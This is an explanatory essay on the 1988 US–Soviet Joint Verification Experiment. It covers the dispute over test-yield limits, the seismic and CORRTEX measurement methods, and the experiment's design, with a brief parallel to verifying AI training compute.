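# The 1988 US–Soviet Joint Verification Experiment as a model for piloting AI verification

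## What dispute was the 1988 experiment meant to settle?

The Joint Verification Experiment (JVE) was a pair of underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union measured together in 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion at the Nevada Test Site on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The two governments wanted to compare rival methods of estimating the size of an explosion. A treaty limiting that size had been awaiting ratification since 1974, and by the 1980s the United States said it was delaying because it could not check the limit well enough.

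### The two treaties

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (kt) of TNT equivalent. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kt. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, forbade underground weapon tests above 150 kt from 31 March 1976. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

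The 150 kt limit was probably chosen because it interfered least with American weapons work, and verification had little to do with it. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kt, and Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer overnight because the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored all three limits.

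The 150 kt limit was still a real constraint. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft, the former deputy head of the American negotiating team, counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above 150 kt between 1972 and 1976. Some of these were rushed through before the limit took effect. The director of Lawrence Livermore, one of the American weapons laboratories, told senators in 1987 that the last big American tests had supplied the data for a new generation of strategic warheads, and that he assumed the Soviets had used theirs the same way.

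A companion agreement, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of May 1976, closed a loophole. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosives to dig, put out burning oil wells and probe the deep crust, and any such blast could have doubled as a weapon test. The treaty limited each peaceful explosion to 150 kt and a group of simultaneous ones to 1,500 kt in total. To avoid having to judge intentions, it classified explosions by location, counting any inside a declared weapons test site as a weapon test and all others as peaceful.

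The Senate approved neither treaty until September 1990. President Carter withdrew both because he wanted a complete ban on testing and feared that opponents would attach many conditions to a lesser treaty. The Reagan administration wanted no further limits, and van der Vink and Paine think it saw early ratification as a first step toward them. Ifft similarly writes that the treaties never had much of a constituency. Both governments nevertheless announced in 1976 that they would observe the 150 kt limit, and international law obliged them, as signatories, not to defeat the treaties' purpose before ratification.

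This left the limit in force without the means of checking it. The negotiators had agreed that each side would give the other the yields of two past tests, with geological data, for every geophysically distinct part of its test sites. The other side could then calibrate its seismometers against explosions of known size. But they would exchange this data only on ratification. The United States declined to ratify because its measurements were too uncertain, so it did not receive the data that would have reduced the uncertainty.

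Ratifying the treaty would not have fully solved the problem, though. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that the treaty gave neither side a way to confirm the yields that the other reported. Many experts therefore doubted the value of the promised data. That is the best argument for Washington's later demand to measure at least some Soviet explosions itself.

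### What a "factor of two" means

In the 1970s the United States estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests by the seismic method, using ground waves recorded at its stations thousands of kilometres away. Officials put the accuracy at "a factor of two". This means that 95% of estimates fall between half and twice the true yield, or between 75 and 300 kt for a 150 kt test.

Most of them fall much closer to the truth than that. The errors are proportional, so it is the logarithm of the estimate that follows the familiar bell curve, with about two standard deviations corresponding to a doubling or a halving. The Office of Technology Assessment worked out the ranges for a 150 kt explosion:

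| Uncertainty factor | Range holding half of all estimates | Range holding 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 118–191 kt | 75–300 kt |
| 1.5 | 130–173 kt | 100–225 kt |
| 1.3 | 138–164 kt | 115–195 kt |

Suppose the Soviet Union had set off a 300 kt explosion, twice the limit. It would have passed as 150 kt or less only if the yield estimate was too low by at least a factor of two. Five estimates in 100 miss by that much, and half of those are too low, so the chance is 2.5%, or one in 40. The chance that two such tests would both pass is one in 1,600, and the chance that three would all pass is about one in 64,000. For a single test, the chance of an estimate of 600 kt or more is also one in 40, and the chance of an estimate of at least 450 kt is roughly one in eight.

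These figures need two corrections, both of which strengthen the sceptics' case. First, the Office thought an estimate would have to reach about 180 to 190 kt, not 150 kt, before anyone could conclude that a violation had probably taken place. On the same curve, a 300 kt test would produce an estimate below 190 kt about one time in ten. Second, the multiplication for repeated tests assumes that each error is independent of the others. The Office attributed most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests to the uncalibrated test site, and an error of that kind shifts every estimate from the site in the same direction, so one in 1,600 is too low.

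Still, a cheat could exploit a shared error only if he knew that American yield estimates were too low, and the public evidence suggested that they were too high.

Congress heard a very different account from Robert Barker, who led the American side in the talks on testing limits. In January and February 1987 he told two Senate committees that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kt might have, "with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". The State Department had used almost the same sentence the year before. A listener would naturally conclude that 300 kt was a likely yield, when it was the upper end of the estimated range.

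Barker's better argument was that most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kt, so even an occasional test at 300 to 450 kt would be militarily useful, and the existing treaty could not rule such tests out. That is a fair worry about a single test, but a much weaker one about a weapons programme that needs a series of tests.

### From accepted precision to "likely" violations

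The Nixon and Ford administrations knew about the factor-of-two uncertainty and accepted it. They reasoned that they would detect sustained testing above the limit, and that a single undetected violation would not bring enough military advantage to matter. The uncertainty they accepted was larger than the phrase now suggests, because in 1974 "a factor of two" described the range containing 90% of estimates, which is equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 at the 95% level.

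As soon as the 150 kt limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed that its estimates needed a bias correction, because an explosion in Kazakhstan produces stronger distant signals than the same explosion in Nevada. The panel then recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it preferred overestimating Soviet tests to missing a violation. As a result, some tests near the limit were bound to look like violations.

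Reagan made the accusation official in his report to Congress of 23 January 1984, reproduced by the Reagan Library (1984), which found that Soviet testing was "a likely violation of legal obligations". In the same sentence, he described the evidence as "ambiguous" and the government as "unable to reach a definitive conclusion". A secret directive, U.S. Government's *NSDD 161*, reaffirmed the finding a year later, again noting the ambiguities. Outside government, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) had already dropped these qualifications by March 1984 and referred simply to "Soviet violations".

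The administration was still making the charge in June 1988, seven weeks before the Nevada test. William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, told a House committee that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and he gave this as the reason for the charge: "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating".

The statistics gave the charge little support. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kt, depending on the method of estimation. The same methods put about as many American tests above 150 kt. When a country tests up to a limit, some estimates can be expected to exceed it. If it fires 20 devices at exactly 150 kt and the other side measures them to within a factor of two, there is a 92% chance that at least one estimate will be 225 kt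 or higher.

Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, told the Senate in 1987 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150 kt limit. That summer, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the accusations of Soviet violations to a failure to allow for the difference in geology between the two countries' test sites. In February 1990 the Bush administration softened the US position, reporting only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the threshold.

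Some Soviet tests may still have exceeded the limit. Ifft, writing long after the Soviet collapse, did not know whether any had, by accident or on purpose, and he was not sure how often American tests had. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two sides had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be a matter for consultation, not a violation.

### On-site measurement or a test ban

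From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for a more precise way to measure yield than distant seismometers. It preferred the hydrodynamic method, which estimates yield from the speed of the shock wave in the rock within metres of the explosion. Lamb (1988) records in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that earlier administrations had thought remote seismic measurement precise enough, but that the State Department now said it was not accurate enough for effective verification.

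Reagan listed his offers in a letter to Senator Robert Dole dated 7 March 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986). His officials had approached Moscow three times in 1983. In 1984 he proposed that experts from each side measure yields directly at the other's test site. In mid-1985 he invited Soviet experts to Nevada, without conditions and with any instruments they liked. A week after the letter, in papers dated 14 March, he named a specific technique, CORRTEX, and invited Soviet scientists to examine it in April (Reagan Library, 1986). CORRTEX tracks the shock wave as it crushes a buried cable.

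Moscow's priority was a complete end to testing. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and asked the United States to do the same. That December he offered to open Soviet test sites to inspection if the United States agreed to stop testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*, the White House welcomed the inspections but refused the condition. Reagan explained why in his letter to Dole. He held that limited testing kept American weapons safe, reliable and effective, and he treated a full ban as a distant goal. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

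The Soviet side stayed with the seismic method of measurement, which both governments had meant to use when they wrote the treaties. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences even agreed to let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismic stations around the Kazakhstan test site.

The two preferences supported each other. Seismometers can detect a secret explosion, so they can help police a complete ban. CORRTEX works only when the tester announces an explosion in advance and lets foreigners place a cable beside it, so it would have nothing to measure under a ban. Making CORRTEX the standard for good verification therefore also made a ban look harder to verify. The administration credited CORRTEX with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, then adopted 1.3 as its new standard for acceptable accuracy. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many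 people thought the number had been chosen to suit CORRTEX.

Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that delay was the aim. They have some good evidence. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in September 1988 that officials who hoped to slow the move towards a test ban saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. But both men were involved in the dispute. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study, which administration witnesses attacked as flawed, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council. They suspect that the Soviet weapons establishment also welcomed CORRTEX as a way to delay a test ban.

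In 1986 Reagan proposed a compromise, which Gorbachev accepted. The two countries would first improve verification of the two existing treaties, then negotiate step by step towards limiting and ultimately ending tests. American and Soviet experts met in Geneva that July. A year later the Soviet side proposed that each country measure a test at the other's site using both CORRTEX and seismic methods. Formal negotiations opened in November 1987, and in January 1988 teams from each country visited the other's test site to prepare.

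Such an experiment could show how closely two methods agreed on the yield of a particular explosion. Deciding how much precision a treaty needs was a political judgement, as the change between Ford and Reagan had already shown, and so was deciding whether to stop testing.

### The parallel with AI

Researchers who study agreements on artificial intelligence have begun to cite the experiment. In the introduction to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) mention it as a case in which Cold War rivals helped arms control by working together on verification. Developers train large AI models on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic these models require, and house thousands of them in datacenters, buildings that supply power and cooling. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used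 to train a model, is the closest equivalent in AI to yield because it is a single quantity that a treaty could limit. Compute verification means checking claims about where AI chips are and what their owners use them for, without relying on the owners' word. Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research to be one of the safer subjects for rivals such as the United States and China to share, because a method for confirming how much compute a training run used would probably not make anyone's AI more capable. They also see a danger, which the test-site negotiators would have recognised, that inspectors admitted to a datacenter to check one claim could learn a good deal about the hardware and its weaknesses.

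## How did the two rival methods measure an explosion?

Both methods estimate yield from the movement of rock, but they measure that movement at very different distances from the explosion. A nuclear device exploded deep underground vaporises the rock around it almost at once, and the expanding gas drives out a shock wave. For the first few milliseconds the pressure is so great that solid rock behaves like a fluid, which is why physicists call this the hydrodynamic phase. CORRTEX tracks the shock wave during this phase, some 10 to 25 metres from the device. The wave then weakens, fractures the rock further out, and turns into the seismic waves that distant stations record. These typically carry less than 5% of the explosion's energy, according to Lamb.

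A radiochemical measurement is more accurate than either. A laboratory compares the fission fragments and fusion products left by the explosion with what was in the device beforehand, and gets the yield to within about 10%. Negotiators did not usually consider this method for a treaty, because foreign inspectors would need access to the site and perhaps some knowledge of the bomb's design, and could learn more about the design from the results. But American scientists used radiochemistry as the standard for judging the other two methods.

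### From a seismogram to a yield

The seismic method has two steps. A seismologist first works out the magnitude of the explosion, usually from the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air and normally arrives first. Van der Vink and Paine give the formula:

mb = log(Amax / T) + C

Here Amax is the largest peak-to-peak ground movement in the first few seconds of the wave, in nanometres. T is the length of one cycle of the wave in seconds, and C corrects for the distance between the explosion and the station. The logarithm is to base 10, so doubling the ground movement adds 0.3 to the magnitude.

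A reading from a single station is unreliable because local geology can focus or scatter the seismic waves. The Office of Technology Assessment put the standard deviation of individual readings at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Correcting for each station's known bias reduces this to between 0.1 and 0.15, and averaging many stations reduces it further.

The next step turns the magnitude into a yield:

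M = A + B log q + bias correction

M is the magnitude and q is the yield in kilotons. Analysts find the constants A and B by plotting the magnitudes of explosions whose yields they already know. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and it kept its values of A and B secret.

Without the bias correction, this formula treats every explosion as if it had taken place in Nevada. The crust there is young and still deforming, and the mantle beneath it is abnormally hot and possibly partly molten. Hot rock absorbs P waves. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 took place at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. The rock there is old and cold and transmits P waves well, which is why the signals from Kazakhstan were stronger.

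American officials had already seen this effect on their own territory. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80 kt device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, where the mantle is cooler. When analysts put its P-wave magnitude into the Nevada formula, they got 300 kt, 3.75 times the announced yield.

Seismologists could estimate the correction for Kazakhstan without going there. Surface waves travel along the outside of the Earth and largely bypass the hot mantle, so seismologists could compare them with P-waves. For explosions with equally strong surface waves, the P-wave magnitudes from the Soviet site were 0.3 to 0.4 units higher than those from Nevada. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also suggested that there was hot rock under the western United States. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that most of this evidence was indirect. The government had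 raised its correction several times over the previous decade as more evidence came in.

A worked example shows how much depended on the correction. The Columbia University seismologist Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, derived a formula for the southwestern part of Shagan River from unclassified data:

mb = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y

Y is the yield in kilotons, and the constant 4.48 already includes a bias correction of 0.35. Suppose the average magnitude from many stations is 6.20. Subtracting 4.48 leaves 1.72, and dividing by 0.79 gives about 2.18, the logarithm of roughly 150, so the yield is about 150 kt, which was the treaty limit. With no bias correction, the same magnitude would give about 415 kt. With half the correction, roughly what the Air Force's scientific panel had recommended in 1977, it would give about 250 kt. An error of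 0.1 in the magnitude changes the yield by about a third.

### Reducing the seismic uncertainty

The "factor of two" uncertainty that American officials quoted in the 1980s applied to yield estimates based only on P waves from a test site that the United States had never calibrated. There were two ways to reduce it.

One way to reduce the uncertainty was to use more kinds of wave. Large explosions also produce Lg waves, which the Earth's crust traps and guides over long distances. Seismologists can also use surface waves to calculate the seismic moment, a measure of the forces at the source. For tests in Nevada, P waves gave an uncertainty factor of 1.45, Lg waves 1.74 and the seismic moment 2.13. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, found that the random errors in the three were independent, and it reduced the factor to 1.33 by taking a weighted average.

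Standard statistics predicts the same figure. If K is a method's uncertainty factor, its precision is proportional to 1/(ln K)², and the precisions of independent methods add up. The three values are about 7.2, 3.3 and 1.7. They total 12.2, which corresponds to an uncertainty factor of 1.33. Even the poor estimate from the seismic moment makes the combined estimate slightly more precise.

Averaging does not correct wrong constants in the formulas, and the constants for Kazakhstan were uncertain. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore expected combining waves to lower the factor for large Soviet tests only to 1.5 or 1.6. The United States would also have to calibrate the site to reach 1.3. Soviet seismologists told American colleagues that they could already measure yields at their own site to within a factor of 1.2.

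Calibration would also make the estimates for every earlier test there more precise. The Office noted an argument that the Soviet Union would have been unlikely to offer to let Americans calibrate the site if it had been testing above the limit. The offer is some evidence of compliance, though a government might have accepted the risk for other reasons.

One calibration shot might not be enough for a whole test site. Sykes compared P waves and Lg waves from Shagan River and found that the difference between them changed steadily from southwest to northeast. An explosion in the northeast gave a P-wave magnitude 0.145 lower than one of equal yield in the southwest, which made its yield look about a third smaller. He divided the site into three areas, each with its own correction, and concluded that P waves could not give yields to better than a factor of 1.4 unless the site was divided in some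 such way. Because of this variation, the original treaty's promise of data for every geophysically distinct area was sensible.

Norwegian and British seismologists had found the same pattern two years earlier. In *Yield Determination of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions*, Ringdal and Marshall (1989) analysed 96 presumed tests at Shagan River but had a yield for only one, a 1965 explosion that the Soviet Union had used to dig a reservoir. They inferred its yield, 111 kt, from the crater's 204 m radius. Every other estimate depended on this figure, so a 10% error in it would have shifted them all by 10%.

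Soviet scientists published the yields of some older tests in 1989, which allows a check on both studies. The table shows two of the largest tests, with all yields in kilotons.

| Date of test | Published Soviet yield | Sykes, P waves | Sykes, Lg waves | Sykes, average | Ringdal and Marshall, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 1972 | 165 | 144 | 165 | 154 | 167 |
| 10 December 1972 | 140 | 125 | 153 | 138 | 162 |

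All of these estimates are within a factor of 1.3 of the published yield, and most are much closer. Ringdal and Marshall did particularly well given that they had only a crater to calibrate with. Sykes used the newly published yields in his final formula, but he got almost the same result when he fitted it without them. That gave outsiders some reason to believe the Soviet figures, which nobody had verified.

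For 66 tests above 10 kt, Sykes's combined estimates had an average precision factor of 1.14. This factor describes how closely the estimates from the two kinds of wave agreed, and a calibration error could still make both estimates wrong. Allowing for that, he judged seismic estimates above about 60 kt to be comparable to CORRTEX's claimed factor of 1.3, and perhaps better. His analysis came three years after the joint tests, and American officials did not have it when they were choosing between the methods.

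### Timing a crushed cable

American scientists had been measuring shock waves with crushable cables since the early 1960s. CORRTEX, which dates from the 1970s, was a better way to read the cables. The Soviet Union had its own hydrodynamic techniques, reportedly including one in which the shock wave destroyed a series of switches in turn. The 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions had already allowed hydrodynamic measurement for groups of explosions totalling more than 150 kt.

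For a test near 150 kt, the nuclear device sits at the bottom of an emplacement hole about 650 m deep. CORRTEX could use a cable in that hole, but the Reagan administration wanted to put the cable in a satellite hole, a second shaft drilled about 10 m away and slightly deeper. A cable there is safer from jets of energy that shoot up the pipes around the device and can crush the cable too early. The cable has to survive weak disturbances but still let the main shock wave crush it.

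A recorder at the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable, one every 10 to 90 millionths of a second. Each pulse travels at about 200,000 km per second and reflects off the point where the cable is crushed, so the round-trip time shows how much cable is left. Lamb put the typical timing error at half a billionth of a second, which corresponds to an error of about 5 cm in locating the crushing point.

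Pythagoras's theorem then gives the radius of the shock wave. Suppose the cable hangs 10 m to the side of the device, and 1.6 milliseconds after the explosion the crushing point has climbed to 16 m above the level of the device. The shock wave has then travelled √(10² + 16²), or about 18.9 m.

To get the yield, the administration proposed a rule called the Los Alamos Formula:

R = a W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^b

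R is the radius of the shock wave in metres, t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds and W is the yield in kilotons. Lamb used a = 6.29 and b = 0.475. The formula uses cube roots because, in the same rock, an explosion eight times as powerful produces the same shock at twice the distance and after twice the time.

The cube root of a 150 kt yield is 5.31. Dividing 1.6 milliseconds by 5.31 gives 0.301, and raising that to the power 0.475 gives 0.565. Multiplying 6.29 by 5.31 and by 0.565 gives 18.9 m, so the reading in the example corresponds to a yield of 150 kt.

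The yield estimate is extremely sensitive to the measured radius. At a fixed time, the formula makes the radius proportional to the yield raised to the power 0.175, so the yield rises with nearly the sixth power of the radius. The shock wave from a 300 kt explosion would have reached only 21.3 m, less than 2.5 m further than one from an explosion half the size. If a surveying error in the cable's position made the radius 19.9 m instead of 18.9 m, the estimate would rise from 150 to about 200 kt. A radius 1 m too small would give about 110 kt. This is why Lamb and the Office of Technology Assessment both warn that a 1 m error shifts the estimate by about 50 kt. Earlier in the explosion, when the shock wave has travelled only 11 m, the estimate shifts by 77 kt per metre of error.

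The electronics were therefore good enough, since 5 cm corresponds to only 2 or 3 kt. Determining the exact relative positions of two shafts at a depth of 650 m was harder, and American teams surveyed them with laser or gyroscopic instruments. A cable that did not hang straight in its hole would also make the yield estimate too high, because the shock wave would crush a greater length of cable than the distance it had travelled.

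### When the formula works

Scientists fitted the shape of the Los Alamos Formula to data from past explosions rather than deriving it from a physical theory. It holds only for a short period when the shock wave happens to travel at nearly the same rate through several different rocks. For a 150 kt explosion, this period runs from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds. The rocks were mostly silicates, and almost all were from the Nevada Test Site. In 1988 nobody had a good explanation for why they behaved alike, and scientists knew the formula failed for some other kinds of rock. Different groups used different values of a and b, and one group's revisions had sometimes changed its estimates by tens of per cent.

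The 62 kt Piledriver test in granite shows that the cable method could be accurate, but that its accuracy depended on which readings analysts used. Lamb had to use data from an older cable system because all CORRTEX data were still classified. Each reading from the cable gives its own estimate of the yield. Van der Vink and Paine report that the readings over 4.5 milliseconds gave yields from about 45 to 175 kt, averaging 110 kt. A narrower window gave 45 to 75 kt, averaging 60 kt, very close to the actual yield. Analysts knew from earlier tests in similar rock which window to choose.

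The formula did much worse on a small explosion in alluvium, the loose sediment found in parts of Nevada. Its estimates ranged from 30% to 82% of the true yield and averaged about 60%. But an analyst could see that something was wrong, because the estimates did not follow the usual U-shaped curve over time.

The equipment around the device can also distort the cable measurement. The calculation assumes a spherical shock wave, but the canisters that hold the device and its instruments can be 15 m long, which may make the wave more like a cylinder. According to van der Vink and Paine, placing the device at one end of its canister can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. A country measuring its own test knows the layout and can allow for it, but a visiting team would need rules on the length of the canister, the width of the hole and the material used to fill it.

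Small explosions are harder to measure this way, because the useful measurements lie closer to the device. For a 10 kt test, the cable would have to be within about 4 m of the centre, which was at or beyond the limit of what drillers could manage. Lamb concluded that the method was not yet reliable for policing limits below several tens of kilotons.

### How strong was the claim for CORRTEX?

The State Department said that, for explosions above 50 kt, CORRTEX agreed with radiochemical measurements in Nevada to within 15%, a factor of 1.15. It expected a factor of 1.3 at Shagan River. American scientists had used CORRTEX on about 100 tests with the cable in the emplacement hole, but the proposal was to put the cable in a satellite hole. Van der Vink and Paine count only four tests of that kind as the basis for the prediction of 1.3.

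Four tests cannot establish a 95% range. A method with a real uncertainty factor of 1.3 would put all four results within 15% of the true yield about one time in four. The older cable system had been used in several dozen satellite holes, which strengthens the case somewhat, but Lamb found that nobody had comprehensively reviewed the evidence. Some scientists who knew the method thought its uncertainty at Shagan River would be larger than 1.3. The official prediction also applied only to kinds of rock in which the United States had already tested, a condition that officials often left out in public.

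Supporters told Congress that CORRTEX was a "direct" measurement and that seismology was not. Lamb, a physicist, rejected the distinction because both methods detect a signal from the explosion after it has passed through rock, and both need a model of the rock to turn that signal into a yield. He also rejected the claim that hydrodynamic measurement inherently removes bias, since a wrong assumption about the rock near the device would bias the result.

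The supporters' argument had some merit, however. The CORRTEX signal crossed 20 m of rock and did not pass through the mantle, so the method avoided the bias that had caused most of the trouble over Soviet yields. But it was much more sensitive to the canister and the rock immediately around it, local details that have less effect on seismic waves from large explosions. Because the two methods had different weaknesses, each was a useful check on the other, and Lamb regarded them as complementary.

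In May 1988, three months before the first joint test, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that hydrodynamic measurement "will not provide a significantly superior yield estimation capability" compared with well-calibrated seismic methods. Both would have an uncertainty factor of about 1.3. This conclusion assumed calibration, which had not happened yet. For an uncalibrated site, the best seismic uncertainty factor was 1.5 or 1.6, so CORRTEX would have had a modest advantage if it performed as promised. The Office suggested using CORRTEX for a few calibration shots and then relying on seismometers.

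At a congressional hearing, administration witnesses attacked the study and said that nobody should use its conclusions to challenge the course of the negotiations. They gave no technical reasons. The House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for some in writing, but van der Vink and Paine say it received none. The committee's chairman then criticised the witnesses for "unsupportable and unsubstantiated charges" in a foreword to the published transcript, a step van der Vink and Paine call unprecedented. Van der Vink was not a neutral source on his own study, but the foreword is on the public record.

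The study's critics could have made the better argument that its sources were not fully independent. Its appendix on hydrodynamic methods drew heavily on a report by Lamb, and Sykes sat on its advisory panel, so the agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it seems. But the panel also included scientists from Livermore and Los Alamos, the laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons, and the 1989 Soviet yields later gave some independent support to the verdict on seismic methods.

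### What each method revealed to the other side

The great attraction of the seismic method was that stations outside the testing country need no permission. Calibration, however, requires the host (the country whose site the other side is measuring) to disclose the yields of some explosions and the geology around them, which lets others re-examine its past tests. Estimating yields below about 50 kt as accurately as those of larger explosions might also require seismic stations on the host's territory. But once the site is calibrated, no foreigners need to be present at a test.

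CORRTEX required foreign personnel on site at every test it measured. Drilling the holes and installing the device and its instruments took 8 to 10 weeks, and the visiting side would want to watch. Lamb expected routine monitoring to keep dozens of foreign personnel at a nuclear weapons test site on a continuing basis, where they could observe the host's preparations.

The visitors would also have to inspect the outside of the canister to check that its size and shape would not spoil the measurement. This was tolerable for an ordinary warhead test but a more serious problem for tests of directed-energy weapons, which were meant to channel the energy of a nuclear explosion into a beam. Those tests needed larger and more complicated canisters and instruments, and a close look at them could reveal design secrets.

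The most sensitive information came from the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that the explosion produces. Cables and recorders near the test tend to pick it up, and a detailed analysis would reveal the weapon's design and how well it had worked. But CORRTEX needed the pulse, because its arrival at the recorder marked the start of the explosion. That time had to be accurate, since in the 150 kt example an error of a tenth of a millisecond would change the estimate by more than 20 kt.

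The solution was to limit what the equipment could record. American engineers built CORRTEX to record the starting time and the length of the cable but not the sensitive detail in the pulse, and the United States could insist that Soviet instruments in Nevada be limited in the same way. The two sides could also require that the recorders be kept inside Faraday cages, metal enclosures that block radio signals. Putting the visitors' cable in a satellite hole also helped, because it kept the cable out of the shaft that held the weapon.

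Limits on canister size would also restrict what the host could test. The American weapons laboratories and the Department of Energy studied this and decided they could accept the limits for the tests planned over the next several years. The government also judged that hosting the Soviet personnel needed to monitor tests in Nevada would be acceptable for both security and the testing programme, and it drew up detailed plans for receiving them.

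## How were the two tests run, and what did they show?

According to Lamb, the Soviet Union first suggested joint experiments in April 1987 to advance the negotiations and compare the two measuring methods. That September, US Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted the idea in principle but could not agree on whose preferred method to use. They resolved this at the Washington summit in December by allowing both.

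Moscow had objected that a cable so close to the device might let the Americans spy on it. It dropped that objection at the summit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Under the agreement the two ministers signed on 9 December, each country would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kt at the other's test site. If the measurements proved accurate, the negotiators would write the methods into the verification rules for both treaties.

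In January 1988, 20 testing experts from each country visited the other country's test site to see how it prepared an explosion. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show the Soviet visitors inspecting a CORRTEX recording trailer and watching workmen bundle cable in a demonstration the Americans staged for them. Drilling began in March, more than two months before the detailed agreement was ready.

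Shultz and Shevardnadze signed that agreement at the Moscow summit on 31 May 1988. Lamb gives this date, and the evidence supports it over two others. A photo caption in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* gives 30 May, but it places the signing at the same meeting as the summit's other arms control agreements. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American record of talks held on 1 June, dates one of those agreements, on missile launches, to Tuesday 31 May. In the same record, Shevardnadze dates the test agreement to "May 1", almost certainly a slip for 31 May.

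Lamb counted 105 single-spaced pages in the agreement and its annex. Shultz told Gorbachev that it ran to 191 pages, perhaps because he was counting a different version. He also called nuclear testing the week's major success. Shevardnadze said both sides hoped to finish the treaty's new verification rules before the explosions. But in their joint statement of the same day, reproduced by the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan and Gorbachev told the negotiators to finish the rules after analysing the experiment.

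### A comparison without a true yield

The agreement allowed each country to measure both explosions by both methods. Each could put cables in the emplacement hole and the satellite hole, so an explosion could produce up to four cable readings. For the seismic estimates, each country designated five distant stations whose recordings both sides could use, and each could also use its own national network.

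On 28 June the two governments exchanged data on five large tests each, all from 1978 to 1987. The data included the tests' yields, the geology around them and the recordings from the five designated stations. An analyst could therefore compare the new explosion with five earlier ones recorded at the same stations, which largely cancels out the peculiarities of each station.

On the eve of the first test, Troy Wade, the acting head of defence programmes at the US Department of Energy, told the press that Americans had never seen Soviet yields before, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The preparations for the experiment had already broken the deadlock over calibration data.

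The exchange also partly answered the objection that neither side could confirm the yields the other reported. If Soviet officials had understated all five yields by a third, a seismic formula based on their figures would have given about 77 kt for an explosion that American cables measured at 115 kt, and the mismatch would have shown that something was wrong. However, Sykes later measured variation across the Shagan River site that could produce a similar discrepancy without any deceit, so one explosion measured on site was a useful check on the Soviet figures but could not prove them.

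The Soviet side had originally wanted each country to supply the device for the explosion at the other's site. American scientists in Kazakhstan would then have measured an American device, and Soviet scientists in Nevada a Soviet one. Each visiting team would have known the device's design, so it could have estimated the yield from that and judged both measurement methods against the estimate. The estimate would have been imperfect, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, but its errors would have been unrelated to the rock, the cables or the seismometers.

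In the end each country exploded its own device. Sending a working nuclear device to a rival's test site would have raised problems of secrecy. But using the host's device left the visitors without an independent value for the yield. Only the host knew the design, so the visitors would have had to trust its figure, which verification was meant to avoid.

To fill the gap, the two sides agreed to treat the cable reading from the emplacement hole as the yield of the explosion. A reasonable argument for this was that it let American scientists check the satellite-hole arrangement, which they wanted to use for monitoring, against the emplacement-hole arrangement, which they knew far better.

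The rule favored CORRTEX in the comparison with seismology, though. Both cables timed the same shock wave in the same rock, so a shared error could affect both readings. If CORRTEX gave yields 10% too high in that rock, the two cables would still agree, and a correct seismic estimate would appear 9% too low. Comparing the methods against the agreed reference value could therefore show that they disagreed, but not which one was wrong.

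The US government also chose not to record seismic waves near the Soviet explosion, although the Soviet side reportedly did so near the American one. Lamb attributes the American choice to Washington's strong advocacy of hydrodynamic methods. In June 1988 the administration told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that comparing CORRTEX with seismic stations on Soviet territory "would serve no practical purpose", while complaining that too little data supported the accuracy claimed for seismology. Van der Vink and Paine recount that the White House had already rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, which Moscow seemed willing to accept.

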